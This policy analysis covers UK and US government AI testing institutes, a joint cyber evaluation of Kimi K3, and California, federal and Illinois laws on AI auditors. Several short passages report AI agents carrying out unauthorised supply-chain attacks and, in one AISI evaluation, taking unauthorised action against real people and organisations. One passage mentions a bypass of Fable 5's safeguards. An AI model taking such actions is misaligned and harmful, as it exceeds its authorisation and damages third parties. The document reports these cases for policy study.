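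AISI seems to have found more vulnerabilities than CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. The difference may be partly due to what each institute lets companies publish, since some of CAISI's work is classified.

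### A joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, which would let anyone run a copy. The institutes could run only a selection of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They published the results on 23 July.

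One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, previously the most capable model at cyberattacks among those with public weights, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

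The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable US models reached 28.5.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven out of ten. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for Kimi K3's true success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. The one success still shows that the model can complete the attack, at least on a network with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

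The institutes had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The assessment reports no change by Moonshot in response.

This was evaluation, because Moonshot had made no claim for the institutes to check and they were not applying a legal limit. They reported how the model compared with others and left readers to decide whether that was acceptable. If Moonshot had claimed that Kimi K3 could not complete such an attack without human help, the same ten attempts would have been verification, and the one success would have refuted the claim.

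The institutes' separate tests follow the same pattern. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers CAISI's most recent test to have a full public report. Z.ai, another Chinese company, had already published the model's weights, so CAISI could test it without anyone's permission. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and that its safeguards and security were mixed.

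In September AISI reported on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, this time looking at its behaviour rather than its ability. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks on software or services that the target relies on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models. AISI again compared the model with others and did not give it a pass or fail.

Such tests carry risks. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that AISI was running took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. To its credit, AISI disclosed the incident, and it also tightened its security. In October it published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unapproved supply-chain attack, though AISI was investigating its own test.

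### Testing without the power to compel

Neither institute can stop a release, fine anyone or make a developer hand over a model. AISI has no direct regulatory powers, but Transformer reports that its findings feed into British regulators' work and that it appears to have more influence across government than CAISI has. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans the British government announced in October contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

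In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* states that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), not CAISI, uses a classified test to determine which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to be covered.

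Neither institute certifies models. To certify a model, an institute would need a requirement to judge it against, and CAISI's mandate covers only guidance and voluntary standards.

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out that car safety works differently. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars to see what would happen to the people inside and publishes the data. It also sets national standards that manufacturers have to meet, and it can order recalls and impose fines. Its tests may be no more rigorous than AISI's, but manufacturers can't ignore the results.

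On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which CAISI belongs to, used export controls to compel Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic responded by shutting both models off for all customers. This was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

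*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) recounts that the trigger was an Amazon researcher's report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which Amazon's chief executive passed on. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed CAISI's director on the model's abilities. Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The department relaxed the controls two weeks later and had lifted them by 1 July.

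Anthropic complained that the order did not specify the security concern. But Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* reports that the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". That would require a link between testing and enforcement that the United States doesn't have at the federal level. State legislatures have gone further, notably in Illinois, which will require annual audits of large developers from 2028.

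### What public money settles

Developers do not pay either institute for a verdict, so neither risks losing a client's fees. This removes one of the financial threats to impartiality that ISO/IEC 17029 requires private verifiers to manage.

CAISI receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer, which also counts a government loan, puts AISI's budget at nearly six times CAISI's. At AVERI's rough prices, CAISI's entire annual budget would pay for at most ten audits at the second of AVERI's four levels.

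The institutes are publicly funded but still depend on developers for access, so they have the same reason as private assessors to stay on good terms with those companies. In Britain, this access is also linked to other government goals. AISI notes that its arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere are part of broader memoranda between those companies and the government. In the 2025 press release renaming the institute, ministers also announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. None of this proves that AISI has softened a finding, but a private auditor would have to disclose that its parent company was negotiating a business deal with the client.

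Britain's access to models also depends on the US government. In September 2026, Bloomberg and Politico reported that the White House had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. That month, AISI said no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access and was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked how long this would last, he said that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

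Governments also decide what their testers look at. In its 2025 announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that AISI would concentrate on security and crime and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". That is a legitimate choice for an elected government, but it means that the public cannot judge whether a model is biased from the absence of AISI findings about bias.

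CAISI has had less protection from politics. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the executive order took effect, according to Wall Street Journal reporting carried by Hindustan Times in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

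The halt was partial. The assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, came out in July. By December the centre was also publishing guidance again, though guidance gives the public no information about particular American models. One draft, open for comment until February 2027, covers how to measure the extra help that AI gives people.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. CAISI's mandate contains a conflict whoever it reports to, because the centre must both test American technology for danger and guard it against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation. CAISI also has an agreement to support evaluations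 for federal purchasing, and in ISO/IEC's terms a government that tests a product it may buy is a second party.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The federation proposes giving the assessments to existing government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers' money. These centres would be well placed to catch technical errors but less able to resist political pressure, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them.

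Legislation could make CAISI harder to sideline. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write its current functions into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft bill would have CAISI license private organisations to audit models, but developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

### The Scale AI arrangement

In February 2025, while it was still the AI Safety Institute, the US institute agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a private company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. Developers of any size could then have Scale run the tests and choose to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad. Scale argued that this would save governments the cost of building their own testing facilities.

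The division of labour was sensible because a public body would help design the test, making it harder for a company to shop around for an easy one, while a private firm would supply the staff and computing. But taking the test and sharing the result were both voluntary, so a developer could have kept a poor score to itself. Scale compared the tests to college readiness exams and mentioned mathematics, reasoning and coding as subjects. A developer would have learned from a good score how capable its model was, but not whether it met any safety requirement.

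It is unclear whether any developer used the service. In June 2025 Meta, a frontier developer, bought a 49% stake in Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. After that, Scale could hardly count as a third party when testing Meta's models, and Meta's rivals had reason not to send it theirs. CAISI's May 2026 announcement of its industry agreements does not mention Scale. CAISI's newer work with outside organisations includes a project with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

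## California's independent verification organisations and similar bills

Several legislatures have since considered having the government approve private organisations to check AI developers, a larger version of the division of labour in the Scale AI arrangement. The theory behind this approach is called regulatory markets. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

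Under this scheme, the government chooses the outcome it wants, such as an accident rate below a certain level, and licenses private regulators whose methods can achieve it. Companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of their choice. Competition gives the regulators a reason to find better and cheaper methods, and the government does not have to write technical rules that soon go out of date.

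The main objection is that developers will choose the most lenient verifier. A more thorough verifier costs more and fails more clients, so it may lose business to a more lenient one. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early California bill, warned of "a race to the bottom" for this reason. Supporters reply that the government can inspect verifiers and revoke their licences. A verifier that loses its licence loses all its clients, which should outweigh the gain from pleasing one of them.

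This reply is weaker if the government judges verifiers mainly by whether disasters happen. Suppose the clients of a lenient verifier run a combined 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and those of a careful verifier run a 0.1% chance. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, for the lenient verifier and 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%, for the careful one, so their records would usually look the same. To tell them apart in time, the government has to examine their work, perhaps by having another team repeat some of it, as AVERI's paper proposed. That requires staff with much the same skills as the verifiers.

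### What SB 813 does

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, after the state Senate had approved the final version by 37 votes to none. The law creates an official status for AI auditors, the independent verification organisation (IVO). GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which builds up the definition of an IVO in layers:

- A "covered AI audit" assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law.
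- An "AI auditor" is a person or organisation that conducts such an audit on behalf of someone else.
- An IVO is an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so.

The law defines auditors by their audits of developers' controls but designates IVOs for their skill at assessing risk. An audit of controls might check that a developer has a filter for dangerous requests, a person responsible for it and a record of its failures, if state law required those things. A risk assessment would try to find out what gets past the filter and how much harm it could do. Under another clause, an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register, so an organisation could apparently become an IVO without doing the work that defines an auditor.

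Applicants to become an independent verification organisation (IVO) must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods they propose to use. The agency will write the detailed criteria, but it must consider at least whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it examines. An IVO may charge those companies reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result.

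The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These must cover failure to follow appropriate standards, material misstatements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and any conduct that calls the IVO's integrity or competence into question. The law does not require the agency to inspect an IVO's work.

Each IVO will send the agency and the legislature an annual report that summarises its standards and methods and lists any relevant changes to its governance, funding or application. The report does not have to include how many companies the IVO examined or how many did badly, so legislators would find little in it to show whether the IVO was too lenient.

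The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and procedures, but no deadline for designating IVOs. An IVO's first annual report comes at least 12 months after its designation, so if the agency takes until the 2028 deadline, the first report will arrive in 2029 at the earliest.

No developer has to hire an IVO. The law explicitly states that it does not make an IVO's services or a covered audit a condition of developing or operating AI in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

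SB 813 therefore omits the compulsion in Hadfield and Clark's scheme and most of the outcome-setting. As late as June 2026, the bill would have created a seven-member commission to write a minimum standard for meeting state law and an "advanced" standard for systems that substantially exceeded it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final law has no commission and has the agency convene working groups on standards. These groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Unless they produce a common standard, two properly designated IVOs could measure quite different things.

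### A register of auditors

A companion bill, AB 1405, became law on the same day and sets compulsory rules for auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without joining a public register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

Registration mostly requires disclosure. Auditors tell the agency which California laws they audit under and which certifications they hold, and they submit their operating procedure, including the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. The agency then issues a number that auditors must include in their advertising. The law requires audit teams to be competent but does not require the agency to check this before registering them, so people can infer much less about an auditor from its registration than they could from its designation as an IVO.

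The independence rules are more demanding:

- An auditor must refuse work if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. A reasonable fee does not count as one.
- It cannot audit anything that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
- It cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
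- Individual auditors cannot seek or accept a job with the client during the audit.

An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. Under the final law the bar ends with the audit, so an auditor could accept an offer from the client immediately afterwards. AVERI's paper recommended a cooling-off period both for auditors who join a client and for client staff who join an auditor, but California kept only the second.

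The audit report must give the scope, results and supporting documentation, and say whether the company followed its own safety procedures, if these are within the scope. It must also state what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access. Where appropriate, the auditor describes how to fix each fault. Such advice is hard to reconcile with the limits on consultancy in ISO/IEC 17029. AB 1405's ban on self-review covers work the auditor did on a system and probably does not extend to this advice.

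The report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. Outsiders will see it only if the company shares it or another law requires its disclosure.

Members of the public can report misconduct by an auditor, and the agency can investigate. An auditor who breaks the rules first gets written notice and a chance to correct the violation, then risks removal from the register and referral to the state's Attorney General. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence and reporting rules if they follow their profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This resembles the approach Brown recommended for the whole field, and it gives accounting firms an early advantage.

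The register may be expensive for such a small profession. The Government Operations Agency estimated that running it would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which analysed an earlier draft. CAISI's whole budget is $10 million. Annual fees cannot exceed the reasonable cost of the scheme, but if 50 auditors had to cover $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000.

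It is also unclear who will need to register. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports probably fall outside the law, since they mostly assess an argument about danger rather than controls required by the state. But SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks, so an audit of whether a developer does so seems to be covered, even if the developer ordered it voluntarily.

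### From a legal shield to a piece of evidence

SB 813 began as a much more powerful bill. In the March 2025 version, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system then injured someone or damaged property, its certificate would have been an affirmative defence, which would have defeated a claim of carelessness but not one of intentional misconduct.

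The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the victim's family could have recovered nothing from the car company or the developer under the bill. The staff added that companies would have had a reason not to look for dangers in a certified product, because knowing about them might make any harm look intentional.

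McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that would protect only developers. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, but the injured person could have rebutted this with evidence. By June 2026 the presumption had also been removed. In July the Assembly committee added a rule that remains, slightly reworded, in the final law. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that someone performed an audit to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

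Suppose a certified system injures a factory worker, who can show that the developer ignored an internal warning. Under the original bill, the certificate would have ended the case unless the worker could prove intent. Under the version that presumed due care, the warning might have been enough to overturn that presumption. Under the law as signed, the court can consider both the audit and the warning without presuming that the developer took due care.

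The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the 2025 bill, argued that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards. If they were right, the final rule changes little. It may also make some developers wary of audits, because a report that lists an uncorrected fault could help the other side in a lawsuit.

### The case for the model, and the case against

The bill's sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit that develops and promotes the IVO model. Fathom says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no donations from corporations, including frontier AI companies. However, it has had an interest in the outcome as a potential certifier. In 2025 it told the Senate committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify.

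Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published in June 2026, argues that government cannot keep up with AI and that companies cannot be trusted to assess their own work. It proposes that separate organisations build AI systems, test them and set the standards. Fathom wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks such as biological weapons or loss of control. For ordinary injuries and property damage, it prefers a voluntary scheme, which it expects companies to join for a market advantage, clearer legal treatment and access to insurance.

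Fathom also insists that an IVO should examine the models with its own tools, and compares this to a crash test rather than an audit of a company's paperwork. California's definition of a covered audit focuses on internal controls, which is closer to a paperwork audit. An IVO may go further, but only if a developer chooses to pay for it.

Consumer and child-advocacy groups objected mainly to the bill's liability shield, but also to giving private bodies public authority under vague criteria. Business groups worried about cost, confusion and a lack of expertise. The California Chamber of Commerce said in 2026 that seven commissioners could not know enough to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The trade association TechNet preferred established bodies such as ISO, and warned that companies would face conflicting state schemes, citing a similar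 proposal in Ohio.

The final law avoids many of these objections by leaving out both the liability shield and the commission. It also requires the agency to align its criteria with existing professional standards where practicable. But without the shield, developers have little reason to take part. Leaving it out at first was probably right, since nobody yet knows how reliable an IVO's conclusions will be, and people should have some reason to trust a certificate before it can defeat an injured person's claim. Still, a voluntary scheme without a strong incentive may not attract enough customers to show whether it works.

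Supporters can argue that the two laws are a first step towards compulsory audits. Legislators had removed independent audits from several earlier AI bills, including SB 53, and as of July 2026 the state had enacted no requirement for an AI audit. Business groups had argued in a letter opposing AB 1405 that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no common standards. The Assembly committee's staff concluded that the obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of rules on who may conduct them and how. The two laws supply some of those rules, so a future bill requiring audits would be harder to oppose on this ground.

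Some AI companies want the law to go further than California has. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the law should require developers to engage a qualified independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report and the most capable models and then publish a review. METR already does something close to this at Anthropic by agreement. Fathom notes that Anthropic's proposal would let the government block a model that an outside assessment found too dangerous, while OpenAI's would give it only an advisory role.

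### Two federal proposals

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed compulsory versions of the same model. Their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, would have applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). CAISI would have licensed the IVOs, and each developer would have had to hire one twice a year. The IVO would have checked whether the developer complied with the act and whether its safety framework and risk controls were adequate. It could have alerted the US Attorney General, who could have asked a court to intervene.

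Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft was so broad it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its authors split it into separate bills. The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with four co-sponsors. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) provides for two separate examinations.

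A "large" frontier developer would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework. A developer counts as large if it has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The auditor would not need a licence, but would need relevant experience and could not have a financial interest in the company. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Under ISO/IEC 17029, this is verification because the auditor checks past conduct against a definite text.

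A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The duty would begin a year after the government first licensed an IVO able to take on a client, which allows for there being very few IVOs. The IVO would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over the wording first.

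The IVO would mostly judge whether the developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which is not verification, despite the organisation's name. Under the bill, precautions meet this standard if they are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping control, causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

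This partly answers NetChoice's question about how much risk is acceptable, but the answer is strange. If an IVO simply compared expected values, it would count a 1% chance of an incident costing $100 billion as a loss of $1 billion. A widely used model might well produce more benefit than that and so pass, although many people would think a 1% chance of such a disaster far too high. Regulations under the bill could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments. Without them, two honest IVOs could disagree about a model because they valued its benefits differently.

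The bill deals with lenient verifiers more directly than California does. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs after approving their methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete or the models it verified did not achieve acceptable risk mitigation. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had not acted. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report faults, but they might protect themselves by listing every conceivable one, which would make the serious ones harder to pick out.

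The rules apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold the Under Secretary could raise but not lower. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing, those models would fall outside the rules until Congress changed the law.

Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI because it leaves technical standards out of the statute. Fathom also supports it but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early. As introduced, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

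### Virginia, Connecticut and the position in December 2026

Two states acted on the model before California did. In April 2026 Virginia ordered a formal study of it, which doesn't license anyone or bind companies. In May Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot as part of a broad AI law, SB 5. According to Fathom, the state sets safety outcomes, independent experts check whether products meet them, and participating companies earn a mark of trust. On paper this is closer to Hadfield and Clark's idea than California's law is, because the government chooses the outcomes. Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5 despite a technology trade group's request for a veto, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

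| Measure | Who approves the verifier | Must developers use one? | Standard | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | No | Methods the IVO proposes; working groups to help identify standards | Signed; criteria due by January 2028 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI | Yes, twice a year | The act's own rules and the adequacy of risk controls | Divided into separate bills |
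| FRONTIER Act: annual audit | Nobody; no licence needed | Yes, for large developers | The developer's own framework | In committee; revision announced |
| FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Yes, for very large developers | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | In committee; revision announced |
| Virginia study | Nobody | No | None yet | Study ordered in April 2026 |
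| Connecticut pilot | Arranged under the state's pilot | No | Outcomes set by the state | Authorised in May 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to pass in its present form. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. The new majority may be keener on regulation, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

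The sponsors are also changing what the bill would do to state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas including third-party audits. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep more protective state laws in force, but the new text had not appeared by the end of the month. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a rival bill on testing and audits that would also let states go further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

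California's two laws might survive even the original wording, since SB 813 imposes no duty on developers and AB 1405 regulates auditors. The revision matters more for a state that requires developers to undergo audits, as Illinois will from 2028.

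## Illinois's compulsory annual audits

Illinois is the first US state to require AI developers to hire an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later.

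The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies only to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the law covers any such developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever the company is based. In July only a handful of models exceeded the computing threshold, but analysts expected about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

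Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of AI startups, called audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). The revenue test should exempt nearly all such companies for now, but Kudon expects it to cover more companies as the industry grows.

A covered company must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. It must also have a safety framework, a written set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks, from 1 January 2028. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports could appear as late as 2029.

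### What the auditor has to decide

The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which contains most of the developer's duties. Under that section, the developer must publish its framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any material change. It must publish a transparency report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them.

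An audit of this kind could answer three different questions, and the act requires answers to two.

| Question | Must the auditor answer it? | Basis in the act |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company publish what the law requires? | Yes | Section 10 lists the documents, and the auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied" |
| Did the company follow its own framework? | Yes | Section 10 requires the company to "implement" and "comply with" the framework |
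| Is the framework good enough? | No | The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, but the act sets no minimum standard for any of them |

The ten topics include how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside assessors. A company complies by describing its approach, even if the approach is poor.

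Two provisions bring the auditor closer to judging quality. The report must include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out its duties, so the auditor can criticise a company that ignores its safety chief. The ban on misleading statements may also require the auditor to compare what a company has said about a danger with its records. Such a comparison could reveal errors like the one METR found, in which Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

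### A weak framework, faithfully followed

Tarn, a hypothetical developer, has a framework that requires staff to ask each new model 50 questions about making biological weapons before release. Tarn treats the model as dangerous and adds a filter only if it gives useful answers to more than half. The head of product approves each release. The framework's provision on outside testing is that Tarn "may consult external experts where appropriate".

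In March 2028 a new model gives useful answers to 20 of the 50 questions. That is 40%, so Tarn releases the model without a filter and reports that it scored below the danger threshold.

The auditor finds the framework on Tarn's website and confirms that it addresses all ten topics. The auditor also confirms from the logs that staff asked the 50 questions before release, used the version that customers received and counted the answers correctly. The head of product signed the approval. Tarn consulted no outside experts, but it had said only that it "may" do so. The auditor correctly reports that Tarn has substantially complied, with no material deviations, even though Tarn is selling a model without a filter that helps with two-fifths of the questions about biological weapons.

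If the next model scores 60%, Tarn could raise its threshold to 70% before the release, then publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change. The auditor would check that Tarn had published the justification, but the act does not require the auditor to find it convincing. Tarn would face greater legal risk if it told customers that its models could not help anyone make a weapon, because that would be a false statement about catastrophic risk.

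Real frameworks have similar gaps. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes "we may also solicit external expert input" as an example of a commitment that nobody can meaningfully audit. The centre still supports the law, partly because checking compliance avoids the unresolved argument over how to measure safety. It wants other states to set standards for what counts as an adequate framework.

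### Who may audit, and what they can see

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, complained in committee that nothing in an early, looser version of the bill would stop "my next-door neighbor" from doing the job. The sponsor then added amendments on who could audit and what an audit should include, and Curran became a co-sponsor.

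However, nobody has to approve the auditor in advance. The developer first judges whether the auditor is competent, and the attorney general could later dispute that judgement in court. In California, by contrast, a state agency will designate independent verification organisations, but developers don't have to hire them.

To keep audits independent, the act forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but not on terms that depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", and it does not explicitly forbid auditors from auditing a framework they helped to write. Auditors who follow professional standards would face such a rule anyway.

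The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions protect secrets, but they make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work. The act mentions only materials and gives no express right to interview staff or test a model, though an auditor could hardly assess whether senior staff have real authority without interviews.

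The auditor's signed report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for better compliance
- the assessment of internal controls
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the names of the people involved, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them.

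The report goes first to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. The developer can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The two offices can also request access to the report, again "with redactions".

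The developer therefore edits the report after the auditor has finished. The next year's auditor could examine whether the cuts were proper, but the act doesn't give the original auditor the right to object publicly, a right METR has at Anthropic.

### Reporting and punishing

The auditor can't fine a developer or stop a release. If the report describes a serious breach, the attorney general decides whether to sue. A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. A developer can be penalized for, among other things, skipping the audit, misleading the public about catastrophic risk or failing to follow its own framework. Under the act, only the attorney general can bring such a case, not private citizens.

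An audit report neither proves a violation in court nor gives the company a legal defence under the act. The attorney general could rely on other evidence, such as a whistleblower's account, to challenge a company that its auditor had cleared.

These penalties are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest covered developer. It is also roughly the lowest price in AVERI's paper for a second-level audit, so skipping the first audit might cost a company no more than buying a good one. The higher penalty for later violations and the embarrassment of being sued give companies better reasons to comply.

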